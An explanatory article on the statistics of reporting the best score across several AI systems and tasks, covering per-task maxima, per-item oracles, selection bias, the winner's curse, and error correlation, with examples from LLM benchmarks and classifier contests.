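# Reporting the best score over a portfolio of learners: selection bias and what best-of-many results can show

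## Learners, tasks and three ways of taking the best score

Best-of-many reporting means testing several artificial intelligence (AI) systems on several tasks and reporting the best score on each task. Often no single system performs as well as the average of these scores suggests, because the scores come from different systems and each may be partly due to luck.

The practice appears in several fields. Researchers who compare classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into categories) run many of them on a collection of datasets and mark the top score on each. Analysts of solver competitions, where programs for hard logical problems compete on a common set of instances, count the instances that at least one entrant solved. Public claims about what "AI" can do rest on the same operation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts eleven benchmarks against human performance,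 and each point shows the score of that year's best model on that benchmark, whichever model it was. A newer example is the score table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its model of that name. Fable 5.2 leads the table on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 with 49.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. A claim that AI now scores 49.1% on the first and 53.9% on the second would combine the results of two different products.

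### The score matrix

Here, a system is anything compared as a single entry. It can be a solver, a language model with its prompt, tools and settings fixed, or a trained learner, which is a program that has finished training before the test begins. The portfolio is the set of systems being compared. A task is a dataset or benchmark with its own score, and an item is one question, example or problem instance in it.

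The results form a score matrix, with a row for each system and a column for each task. Each cell holds one system's average over the items of one task. That average is computed from a record of which items the system got right, which many publications leave out.

Let $Y_{jti}$ be 1 if system $j$ solves item $i$ of task $t$ and 0 if it fails, and let $s_{jt}$ be the average of these over the $n_t$ items of the task. With $T$ tasks, there are three natural ways to take "the best score":

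$$B = \max_j \frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_{jt} \qquad M = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \max_j s_{jt} \qquad O = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_i \max_j Y_{jti}$$

$B$ is the highest average over all tasks that any single system achieves. $M$ is the average of the top scores on each task, which may come from different systems. $O$ is the score of the per-item oracle, a hypothetical selector that counts an item as solved if any system in the portfolio solved it. Solver researchers call this oracle the virtual best solver. The three scores differ only in when they take the maximum over systems. $B$ takes it after averaging across tasks, $M$ takes it for each task before that averaging, and $O$ takes it earlier still, for each item.

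The three scores always satisfy $B \le M \le O$. The single best system can't beat the highest score on any task, so its average, $B$, can't exceed $M$, the average of those highest scores. The oracle counts every item that a task's winner solved, plus any that only other systems solved, so $M$ can't exceed $O$. $B$ equals $M$ only if one system is top or tied for top on every task, and $M$ equals $O$ only if each task's winner solved every item that any system solved.

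In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a matrix of scores that can be used to calculate all three figures. They ran 13 large language models on ten benchmarks and averaged the scores over five random test splits, each holding 30% of the items. Three of the models scored highest on at least one benchmark. Their scores are shown below in per cent, with the matrix's rows and columns swapped.

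| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Per-task maximum | Per-item oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 87.78 | 82.22 | 41.11 | 87.78 | 93.33 |
| LiveMathBench (mathematics) | 82.16 | 46.49 | 61.62 | 82.16 | 84.32 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 85.68 | 77.54 | 56.34 | 85.68 | 91.61 |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 16.67 | 34.53 | 35.33 | 35.33 | 66.00 |
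| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 84.33 | 84.00 | 71.33 | 84.33 | 97.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 26.57 | 21.43 | 4.79 | 26.57 | 50.96 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 88.49 | 86.73 | 83.76 | 88.49 | 95.20 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 48.47 | 54.51 | 15.55 | 54.51 | 85.12 |
| ArenaHard (instruction following) | 69.90 | 77.17 | 54.08 | 77.17 | 99.47 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 69.52 | 43.33 | 48.81 | 69.52 | 93.57 |
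| Average | 65.96 | 60.80 | 47.27 | 69.16 | 85.66 |

$B$ is 65.96 (GPT-5), $M$ is 69.16 and $O$ is 85.66. For a portfolio of 20 small models on 15 datasets in the same study, $B$ is 68.01, $M$ is 73.10 and $O$ is 91.64. In both cases the increase from $M$ to $O$ is several times the increase from $B$ to $M$.

More than half of the 3.2-point gap between $B$ and $M$ comes from one cell, GPT-5's 16.67% on SWE-Bench. If GPT-5 had led on SWE-Bench as well, the gap would have been about 1.3 points. Stanford HAI put the same model at about 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of that benchmark. The tools and instructions around the model probably account for much of the difference between the two scores, so the definition of a system has to include them.

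### Two specialists

The gap between $B$ and $M$ is easier to see in an invented example without noise. Learner A has a true accuracy of 80% on one task and 60% on another, and learner B has the reverse.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Learner B | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Per-task maximum | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Neither learner averages 80%. Whoever installs A gets 70%, and so does whoever installs B.

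Someone who has both learners and knows which task is at hand can still reach the 80% by using A for task 1 and B for task 2. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) gives a general formula for the best accuracy any chooser can reach from a stated signal seen before any system answers. If the signal is the name of the task and the tasks carry equal weight, the formula reduces to the average of the true per-task maxima. A chooser can then get at most $B$ knowing nothing about the item, $M$ knowing the task, and $O$ knowing the outcomes.

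The per-item oracle's score here can be computed only from the item-by-item record, not from the matrix, because it depends on how often both learners fail on the same item. If B solves only items that A also solves on task 1, and A solves only items that B also solves on task 2, the oracle gets 80%. If the two learners err independently, both fail on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the items and the oracle gets 92%. If they never fail on the same item, it gets 100%.

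### Headroom and luck

Real matrices hold observed scores, which come from a limited number of items and often from a single run. A system's true score is the average it would get over unlimited items of the same kind and, if its answers vary from run to run, over unlimited runs. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in *New Report*, its summary of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on the exact questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider universe of similar questions, which is the true score meant here. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

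Let $B$ and $M$ now stand for the figures that true scores would give, and $\hat M$ for the average of per-task maxima that a researcher actually reports. The excess of the report over the single best system's true score splits in two:

$$\hat M - B = (M - B) + (\hat M - M)$$

The term $M - B$ is headroom, the true gain from using the best system for each task instead of one system for all. It remains on new items, though no fixed system in the portfolio achieves it. $\hat M - M$ is luck. It can be negative in a single experiment but not on average, because the observed maximum on a task is never below the observed score of the system that is truly best there, and that score averages out to the system's true score. The size of the luck term depends on the number of systems and items, among other things.

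In the two-specialist case, the whole gain from taking the best score on each task was headroom. Suppose instead that A and B each have a true accuracy of 70% on both tasks, and that on a test of 100 items per task, by chance, A scores 74% and 67% and B scores 68% and 73%. The per-task maxima average 73.5%. The headroom is zero, even though the scores resemble those of two mild specialists, and the winners would score about 70% on fresh items.

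Something similar happened in the table above. Claude Sonnet 4 has the best SWE-Bench score, 0.8 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both models scored 34.60% on the full set of 500 items. The random splits determined which of the two had the best score.

For the per-item oracle, luck comes mainly from variation between runs. A model that solves a problem in half its attempts may happen to solve it in the recorded attempt, and the oracle then counts the problem as solved. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, measured this effect by drawing 30 answers from each of three models on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The best single model was right 96.13% of the time. Choosing the model with the highest success rate for each problem would give 97.40%, and calling all three models once and keeping any correct answer would give about 97.99%. The 1.27-point gain from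 choosing a model for each problem estimates headroom, but slightly overstates it because the same 30 answers were used to choose the model and to score it. The remaining 0.59 points are luck, in the sense that no rule that picks one model per problem could gain them. A benchmark that kept only one answer per model would have reported an oracle score between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which answer it kept.

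Luck accounted for about a third of the gap in Chen's data, but the share varies. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, relabelled the items of a nine-model benchmark by the majority outcome of ten answers instead of one. The oracle score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, while the best real method of choosing a model scored roughly 68%, so most of the gap between them was not run-to-run noise. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports a comparable check on a different sort of portfolio, in which the options are votes over 1, 2, 4 or more answers from one model. Choosing the best number of answers for each problem in hindsight beat a single answer by 14 points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model. When half of the answers were used to make the choice and the other half to score it, the hindsight figure dropped by 2.2 and 2.6 points respectively.

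The oracle score is especially unreliable on multiple-choice questions. If 13 systems guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 98% of the items (1 − 0.75¹³). The oracle in the table gets 97% on GPQA, which has four options per question. The 13 models did much better than guessing, but that 97% is poor evidence of their combined ability.

### Ensembles, selectors and dropped tasks

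An ensemble merges its members' answers into one, for instance by majority vote, without knowing which answer is right. It is a system with its own row in the matrix, and somebody has to run it to learn its score. Being able to combine the systems therefore doesn't justify reporting a per-task maximum, though people sometimes defend it that way. An ensemble may score worse than one of its members. The headline finding of *When Self-Consistency Backfires* is that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems. An ensemble may also score better than the oracle. If one member gives 50% to wrong option X and 45% to the right one, and another gives 50% to wrong option Y and 45% to the right one, averaging their probabilities picks the right option although both members missed it.

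A selector, also called a router, must pick one system for each task or item before seeing the correct answers. *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a mapping from problem instances to algorithms, usually learned from measurable features of the instance, and counts the computing those features require against the selector. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (Dang, 2022) points out that one can instead run a whole portfolio of solvers in parallel and stop when one finishes, which reaches the oracle's result but takes extra computing. With language models, this works only where something can check the answers.

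Selectors that see only the question tend to land near $M$ and well short of $O$. The best one that Li and colleagues tested on the 13 large models groups similar questions and sends each group to the model with the best record on it. When it ignored cost, it averaged 68.58%, just under the 69.16% average of the per-task maxima. On SimpleQA it scored 57.55%, above the per-task maximum of 54.51%, which is possible because a selector can switch models within a task. Lu and colleagues tried 21 methods on five benchmarks, and even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. With eight smaller models, Shihab and colleagues' strongest question-only selector closed 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap between the best fixed model and the oracle.

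Adding a system to the portfolio can never lower $B$, $M$ or $O$, because a maximum over more rows is at least as high. It can make a selector worse, since the selector has one more way to choose wrongly. In *OrchSLM* (2026), a study of up to seven small language models, the oracle's score kept rising as the pool grew, while the accuracy of the actual routing typically peaked at three or four models.

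Dropping unfavourable tasks is different because it removes columns and leaves the system unchanged. If the makers of learner A publish only task 1, they report 80%, the same number that the per-task maximum gave. Their score accurately describes a real system on fewer tasks, whereas the per-task maximum covers both tasks but describes neither learner. The choice of tasks can also determine which model ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, using each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, and six different models ranked first in at least one set.

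## Why the highest of several noisy scores is too high

Testing systems on a limited number of items introduces error into their scores. This error averages out to zero for a system chosen before the test, but it makes the top system's score too high on average, because a lucky draw of items can help put a system first.

### The inequality

Consider one task and $J$ systems. Let $\mu_j$ be the true score of system $j$ and $s_j$ its observed score. Suppose each observed score is unbiased, so that $E[s_j] = \mu_j$, where $E$ stands for the average over all the tests of this kind that might have occurred. Let $\mu^*$ be the highest true score and $b$ a system that has it. As noted earlier, the highest observed score is never below $b$'s:

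$$\max_j s_j \ge s_b$$

Averaging both sides gives

$$E[\max_j s_j] \ge E[s_b] = \mu^*$$

So the winning score is, on average, at least the true score of the best system. This holds whenever the scores are unbiased, even if some are noisier than others or their errors are related.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) gives a more exact form of the same theorem. The winning score is too high on average unless every system with the highest true score is certain to come top or tie for top. Suppose two systems each answer one question, independently, with an even chance of being right. Both have a true score of 50%, but at least one of them is right three times in four, so the best score averages 75%.

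No formula removes this bias in every case. Van Hasselt explains that a sensible estimate changes smoothly with the data, but the true maximum has a kink where two systems have equal true scores, and nobody can locate that point without knowing those scores. Mathematicians had already proved that no estimate of $\mu^*$ is unbiased in general, even for two normal distributions.

### Optimism, regret and the winner's curse

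Let $W$ be the system with the highest test score, so that $s_W$ is the reported maximum. We can compare $s_W$ with the highest true score among the systems or with the true score of $W$. The two comparisons give different answers whenever $W$ does not have the highest true score.

$$\text{optimism} = E[s_W] - \mu^*$$
$$\text{regret} = \mu^* - E[\mu_W]$$
$$\text{winner's curse} = E[s_W - \mu_W]$$

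Adding the first two lines cancels $\mu^*$ and leaves the third, so the winner's curse equals optimism plus regret. Optimism can't be negative because of the inequality above, and regret can't be negative because no system has a true score above $\mu^*$.

Optimism is the relevant error when estimating how good the best available system is, but someone who installs the winner faces the whole winner's curse, which is how far that system will fall short of its reported score on fresh items. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same disappointment in business decisions, where a manager who picks the project with the highest estimated value gets less than that estimate on average, even if every estimate was unbiased. The older term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, in which the winning bidder tends to be one who overestimated the prize.

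The luck term $\hat M - M$ defined earlier is, on average, this optimism averaged over the tasks.

### The best of many equal systems

If all $J$ systems have the same true score, picking the wrong one costs nothing. Regret is zero, and the winner's curse is all optimism. The distribution of the winning score is then easy to write down. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one system scores at most $x$. The highest score is at most $x$ only if every system's score is, so for independent systems

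$$P(\max_j s_j \le x) = F(x)^J$$

For systems of different ability, the right-hand side becomes the product of their separate probabilities $F_j(x)$.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) applies this to a contest in guessing coin flips. Each entrant predicts 20 flips of a fair coin, so everyone has a true score of 50%. A single guesser gets 18 or more right with probability 0.00020. With 1,000 independent guessers, the probability that at least one does so is $1 - (1 - 0.00020)^{1000}$, or 0.18. The organisers therefore have nearly a one in five chance of announcing a predictor that scored at least 90%, even if nobody cheats. By the same formula, the winning score averages about 85%.

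For larger tests a normal approximation is convenient. On $n$ items, a system with true score $\mu$ has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/n}$, and

$$E[\max_j s_j] \approx \mu + e_J\,\sigma, \qquad e_J = J\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{J-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

Here $e_J$ is the average of the highest of $J$ draws from a standard normal distribution, with density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$. The integral is a special case of the one in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), and a computer has to evaluate it numerically. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) found in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* that $(0.2069 \ln\ln J + 0.942)^4$ is close to $e_J$ for any $J$ from 2 to 100 million. The value of $e_J$ is 0.56 for two systems, 1.54 for 10,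 2.5 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Møllersen and Holsbø calculated the average winning score in contests of several sizes between equal, independent classifiers. The last column below adds the normal approximation for comparison.

| Classifiers | Items | True accuracy | Average best score | Excess (points) | Excess by normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 90% | 91.73% | 1.73 | 1.78 |
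| 100 | 3,000 | 90% | 91.35% | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 90% | 91.96% | 1.96 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 92.94% | 2.94 | 3.08 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 90.96% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 85% | 87.07% | 2.07 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% | 96.24% | 1.24 | 1.29 |

An excess of 1.73 points is enough to hide real progress. Suppose a new classifier enters the first contest in the table with a true accuracy of about 91.1%, the upper end of the 95% interval around 90%. A score of 91.1% would usually count as significantly better than 90%. The new classifier is more accurate than all 1,000 already entered, but its chance of scoring at least 91.73%, the average record, is only 0.10. Researchers who treat the record as the level to beat would wrongly dismiss about nine in ten classifiers this accurate.

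The number of items matters more than the number of entrants. Going from 1,000 classifiers to 5,000 adds 0.23 points to the excess, while going from 1,000 items to 10,000 removes about two points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving the excess takes about four times as many items. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, state the same rule for public leaderboards of language models. They used resampling to estimate the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks, and their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest, 3.86 and 3.07, came from the two benchmarks with only 50 items, and the smallest came from one with 988.

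A large test set can still give noisy scores if few of its cases are positive. Researchers in medical screening often report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated classifiers with a true AUC of 0.90 on 3,000 cases, of which only 51 were positive, a proportion they took from a melanoma detection contest. The best AUC averaged 0.956, which is more than 0.05 above the true value purely by chance.

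### Records that rise without progress

Because $e_J$ grows with $J$, the record tends to rise as more systems enter, even if none is better than the last. On a 500-item benchmark where every system has a true score of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the record will average about 82.8% after 10 entrants, 84.5% after 100 and 85.8% after 1,000. A chart of the record over time would look like steady but slowing progress.

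The number of new records is a better clue to whether systems are improving than the height of those records. If $J$ equally good systems arrive in random order, the latest has a $1/J$ chance of having the top score, ignoring ties. After the first entry, the record should therefore rise $1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/J$ times on average, which is 1.9 times for 10 systems and 6.5 for 1,000.

Xu and colleagues counted 13 rises in the top score on SWE-bench Verified during 2025. The leaderboard held 173 systems by February 2026. If all of them were equally good, we would expect fewer than five rises over the leaderboard's entire history, so luck can't explain the whole increase. But the researchers estimate that the current top score, 79.2%, is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 rises were smaller than that, and the median rise was 0.8 points. This comparison is rough, because each previous record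 was inflated too and part of the inflation cancels when one subtracts one record from the next, but it is still a reason to doubt that each new leader was better than the one before.

The estimate of 0.9 points is much lower than the excess of about 4.9 points that the formula for equal, independent systems gives for 173 systems with true scores near 79% on 500 items. The formula's assumptions don't hold on real leaderboards, where systems vary in ability and tend to fail on the same items.

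### Unequal ability

A weak system needs a lot of luck to win, so it adds little to the winning score. How much it adds depends on the gap in ability relative to the noise. Smith and Winkler calculated the effect for three options with equally spaced true values and independent normal errors. Their original figures understated it, and they replaced them in a *Correction to* the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) after a reader noticed the error. Some of the corrected values are below, with gaps and disappointment measured in standard errors.

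| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

"Disappointment" is the winner's curse as defined above. With a gap of one standard error, the chooser picks an inferior option 27% of the time and loses at least one unit each time, so regret makes up at least half of the 0.54. The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22 for a gap of one and 0.05 for a gap of two. Readers who relied on those figures would have thought that modest differences in ability nearly remove the problem.

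In large contests, even small differences in true accuracy can noticeably reduce the excess in the top score. When Møllersen and Holsbø spread the true accuracies of their 1,000 classifiers evenly over 2.5 points, keeping the best at about 90%, the average excess on 3,000 items fell from 1.73 points to 1.29, because only the classifiers near the top of the range still had a realistic chance of winning.

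Two parts of the tool-use benchmark τ²-Bench show the same thing on real data. Xu and colleagues had results for seven models on 114 items in each part. In the retail part, five models were too close to separate, and the top score was inflated by an estimated 2.2 points. In the telecom part, one model led clearly with 98.25%, and the estimated inflation was 0.18 points, about a twelfth as much. Scores near 100% vary less, which probably explains a factor of about three in this difference, and the clear lead would account for the rest.

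The list of scores often shows whether the leader stands apart. Møllersen and Holsbø examined two contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. In one, on predicting obesity risk, the winner of 3,558 teams scored 91.16% on 13,840 items, and the 95% interval around that score contained 921 teams. In the other, on recognising diseases of cassava leaves, the winner of 3,752 teams scored 91.32% and the runner-up 90.43%. No other team fell within the winner's interval, so the number of entrants probably doesn't explain the lead.

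### Systems that fail on the same items

Only luck that differs between systems biases the maximum. If a test happens to contain easy items, every system's score goes up. Luck that raises or lowers all the scores together doesn't affect which system scores highest, and it averages out to zero.

A standard way of writing equally correlated normal errors, which appears for example in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026), makes this precise. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, system $j$'s error in units of its standard error is

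$$X_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_j$$

where $Z_0$ is the luck that all systems share, $Z_j$ is the luck of system $j$ alone, and all of these are independent standard normal variables. The shared part comes out of the maximum, and its average is zero:

$$E[\max_j X_j] = \sqrt{\rho}\,E[Z_0] + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E[\max_j Z_j] = \sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_J$$

A correlation of $\rho$ thus multiplies the excess by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.36 removes 20% of the excess and one of 0.6 removes 37%, but removing 90% takes a correlation of 0.99.

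The best evidence on how alike systems are comes from image classifiers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so nearly a third of the test could not affect any model's rank. The researchers suggest this similarity is one reason ImageNet remained useful after years of repeated testing.

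Models in that study were right 75.6% of the time on average. If two models with that accuracy agree on 85% of items, the correlation between them is about 0.59. The same calculation gives about 0.60 for 20 models in the study that an automatic design search had tried on small images. These models were much more accurate, averaging 96.8%, and agreed on 97.5% of items. If a correlation of 0.6 also held in the 500-item example above, the highest score among 1,000 equally accurate entrants would average about 83.7% instead of 85.8%.

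Møllersen and Holsbø used the ImageNet figures in their own simulation but took the correlation between two classifiers to be 0.36. This looks like a slip, since their printed formula gives 0.59. With 0.36, the average excess fell from 1.73 points to 1.40, close to the value expected from the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With 0.59, it would be about 1.1. When they included both correlation and unequal ability, the excess fell to 1.01.

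Language models also share errors. Failing on the same questions reduces the bias, but the published figures measure something slightly different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models and among related ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But two models could give the same wrong answer whenever both fail and still fail mostly on different questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, but those are errors in stated probabilities, not right and wrong answers. A plainer reason to expect overlap on SWE-bench Verified is that three of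 the top seven entries in the February 2026 snapshot are different software tools around the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus.

Correlation between the scores makes the highest one less biased but not more precise. In the simulation by Møllersen and Holsbø, correlation roughly doubled the standard deviation of the highest score, from 0.18 to 0.35 points, because shared chance errors raised or lowered all the scores together. The upper end of the 95% interval for the highest score hardly changed, falling from 92.13% to 92.07%.

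### The worst case and 448 measured cases

All these figures depend on assumptions about the errors. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) bound the optimism while assuming very little about them. If $V$ is the sum of the variances of the $J$ observed scores, the optimism is at most $c\sqrt{V}$, where the constant $c$ depends on how the errors relate to each other. The constants are sharp, meaning that no smaller one would work for every case of that type. Those in the second and third rows below are new, and the proofs are machine-checked.

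| What one knows about the errors | Sharp constant $c$ | Value for 8 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\sqrt{(J-1)/J}$ | 0.935 |
| No two systems have negatively correlated errors | $(J-1)/J$ | 0.875 |
| Independent | $\sqrt{(J-1)/(2J)}$ | 0.661 |
| Independent with identical distributions | $(J-1)/\sqrt{J(2J-1)}$ | 0.639 |

For eight equally good systems with independent normal errors of equal size, the ratio of optimism to $\sqrt{V}$ is 0.503. In the worst independent case, one system has no noise, so the maximum can't fall below its score, and the others occasionally score higher. With two systems, let one always score exactly its true value and let the other score one point above or below that value with equal probability. The maximum is then one point too high half the time and correct otherwise, so the optimism is 0.5 points. $V$ is 1, so the ratio is 0.5, which matches the formula.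 This corrects van Hasselt's suggestion that independent, identically distributed scores were the worst case.

To see how close practice comes to these ceilings, Viakhirev and colleagues simulated system selection in 448 cases. They made eight candidates from one seven-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by varying whether its answers involved randomness, whether the prompt included worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step. They ran these candidates on four benchmarks and added five pools of up to 16 conventional classifiers. They treated each candidate's score on the full set of items as its true score, then drew small tests from that set 20,000 times for each case. In half of the cases, all candidates answered the same items, while in the other half the researchers divided the same total number of items among the candidates, so that each answered different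 ones.

If all the candidates were equally good, the optimism would equal the average largest error among them. This average was a median of 75% of the ceiling with separate items and 37% with shared items. The ceilings are therefore safe limits but poor predictions of the optimism, especially for shared items, where the ceiling was typically 4.5 to 11.7 times the actual optimism.

The test's design made a large difference. The results below are in percentage points and cover the eight candidates on MMLU-Pro, with 64 items in total.

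| | 64 shared items | 8 separate items each |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 3.09 | 18.87 |
| Regret | 0.44 | 2.54 |
| Winner's curse | 3.53 | 21.41 |
| Average largest error | 5.15 | 24.07 |

(The paper at one point describes 3.09 as the amount by which the winner's score overstates its own accuracy. By the paper's definitions that amount is 3.53.)

Three factors, calculated from the figures above, make optimism about six times as large with separate items. First, each candidate answers 8 items instead of 64, which multiplies its standard error by $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, from about 6 points to about 17. Second, candidates no longer answer the same items, so one may draw eight easy questions and another eight hard ones. This adds a factor of about 1.65, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.63 between candidates on shared items, similar to that between the image classifiers. The last factor, about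 1.3, comes from real differences in ability. With errors of 6 points, the better candidates usually stay ahead and the others contribute little to the maximum, but errors of 17 points outweigh the differences in ability, so almost any candidate can score highest.

Across the study, shared items gave less optimism in all 220 comparisons precise enough to judge, and the median ratio was 4.85. Dividing a fixed number of observations among more candidates increases the optimism, as van Hasselt found in a simulation of internet advertisements. When he divided 100,000 visitors among 1,000 advertisements that all had a click rate of 50%, the best observed rate was more than 15 points too high. With the same visitors divided among ten advertisements, the normal formula gives an excess of about 0.8 points.

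Regret was sometimes almost as large as optimism. With 64 shared items from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, optimism was 1.19 points and regret was 0.92. The reported maximum was only slightly above what the best candidate could do, but the winning candidate would on average fall 2.1 points short of its reported score.

The eight language-model candidates were all versions of one small model and presumably resemble each other more than rival companies' products do, so shared items may help less on a public leaderboard. The study also found that the normal approximation overstated the optimism when true accuracies were close to 100%. In three of the classifier pools, all eight candidates had a true accuracy above 95%. When each candidate was scored on its own eight items, the approximation predicted an optimism of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual optimism was 2.1 to 2.4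 points because no score can exceed 100%.

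## Choosing the best learner separately for each task

An average over many tasks is usually more reliable than a score on one task, because a learner's good luck on one task tends to cancel its bad luck on another. This works when the learner stays the same across tasks, but it fails when a researcher picks the best-scoring learner separately for each task, because each winner's luck is good on average.

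### Ten equal learners on twenty tasks

Suppose 10 learners each have a true accuracy of 70% on all of 20 tasks. Each task has 100 items, and the learners' errors are independent. The standard error of a learner's score on one task is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or 4.58 points. By the earlier formula for the expected maximum, the highest of ten such scores is too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, or 7.1 points. The top score on each task therefore averages about 77.1%, and so does the mean of the 20 top scores.

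A researcher who averages each learner's scores across tasks before picking the best learner gets a much lower figure. Each average covers 2,000 items, so its standard error is $4.58/\sqrt{20}$, or 1.02 points. The best of the ten averages is too high by 1.54 × 1.02 = 1.6 points, so the researcher reports about 71.6%.

With $\sigma$ for the standard error on one task, the two excesses for $J$ equal learners on $T$ tasks are

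$$\text{single best system: } \frac{e_J\,\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} \qquad\qquad \text{per-task maxima: } e_J\,\sigma$$

The number of tasks appears only in the first. The table below shows the results for several values of $T$, with a second pair of columns for learners whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Tasks | Single best, independent | Per-task maxima, independent | Single best, correlation 0.5 | Per-task maxima, correlation 0.5 |
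|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 77.1% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| 20 | 71.6% | 77.1% | 71.1% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 70.7% | 77.1% | 70.5% | 75.0% |

Correlation reduces both excesses by about 29%. The per-task excess falls to about 5 points, but on 20 tasks it is still 4.5 times the excess of the single best learner.

More tasks make the average of the top scores more stable. The standard deviation is about 2.7 points for the top score on one task and about 0.6 points for the average of 20 top scores. Repeating the whole experiment with new items would nearly always give a result between 76% and 78%. Every repetition would still be about 7 points too high, and a researcher could easily mistake the stability for accuracy.

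Only more items per task would reduce the excess, and bringing it down to 1.6 points per task would take 2,000 items in each task instead of 100. Splitting the researcher's existing 2,000 items into 100 tasks of 20 would increase the excess, and the maxima would average about 85%. The excess can grow in the same way when someone breaks a benchmark down by subject and reports the best model in each.

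The list of winners would also be misleading. Ignoring ties, each learner comes top on two of the 20 tasks on average, and about nine of the ten learners come top at least once. All ten are equally good on every task, but the list makes them look like specialists.

### Shuffled labels

Nobody knows a learner's true accuracy on a real task, but researchers can make data that contain nothing to learn. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, did this with gene-activity measurements from two studies, one of colon cancer and one of prostate cancer. They shuffled the labels that marked each tissue sample as tumour or normal, taking care that the shuffled labels could not resemble the true ones by chance, so the genes carried no information about the labels.

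Boulesteix and Strobl then ran 124 variants of ten standard classification methods. The variants differed in how many genes they used, how they selected those genes, and a few other settings. They estimated each variant's error by five-fold cross-validation, repeated everything for 20 shuffles of each dataset, and recorded the lowest error each time.

| | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour and normal samples | 40 and 22 | 52 and 50 |
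| Median error of all variants | 43% | 52% |
| Error from always naming the larger class | 35.5% | 49.0% |
| Median lowest error of the 124 variants | 31% | 41% |

Reporting only the best variant would typically have given 69% accuracy on the colon data and 59% on the prostate data, even though the labels were pure noise.

On shuffled labels, no rule can truly do better than ignoring the genes and always naming the larger class, which gives an error of 35.5% on the colon data. The colon result of 31% is therefore too optimistic by about 4.5 points, and the prostate result of 41% by about 8. Comparing both results with a coin flip's 50% makes colon look worse, with a gap of 19 points against 9, but most of the colon gap comes from the unequal class sizes. Three of the methods had median errors of 36% or 37% on the shuffled colon data, so some of the methods probably learned to favour the larger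 class.

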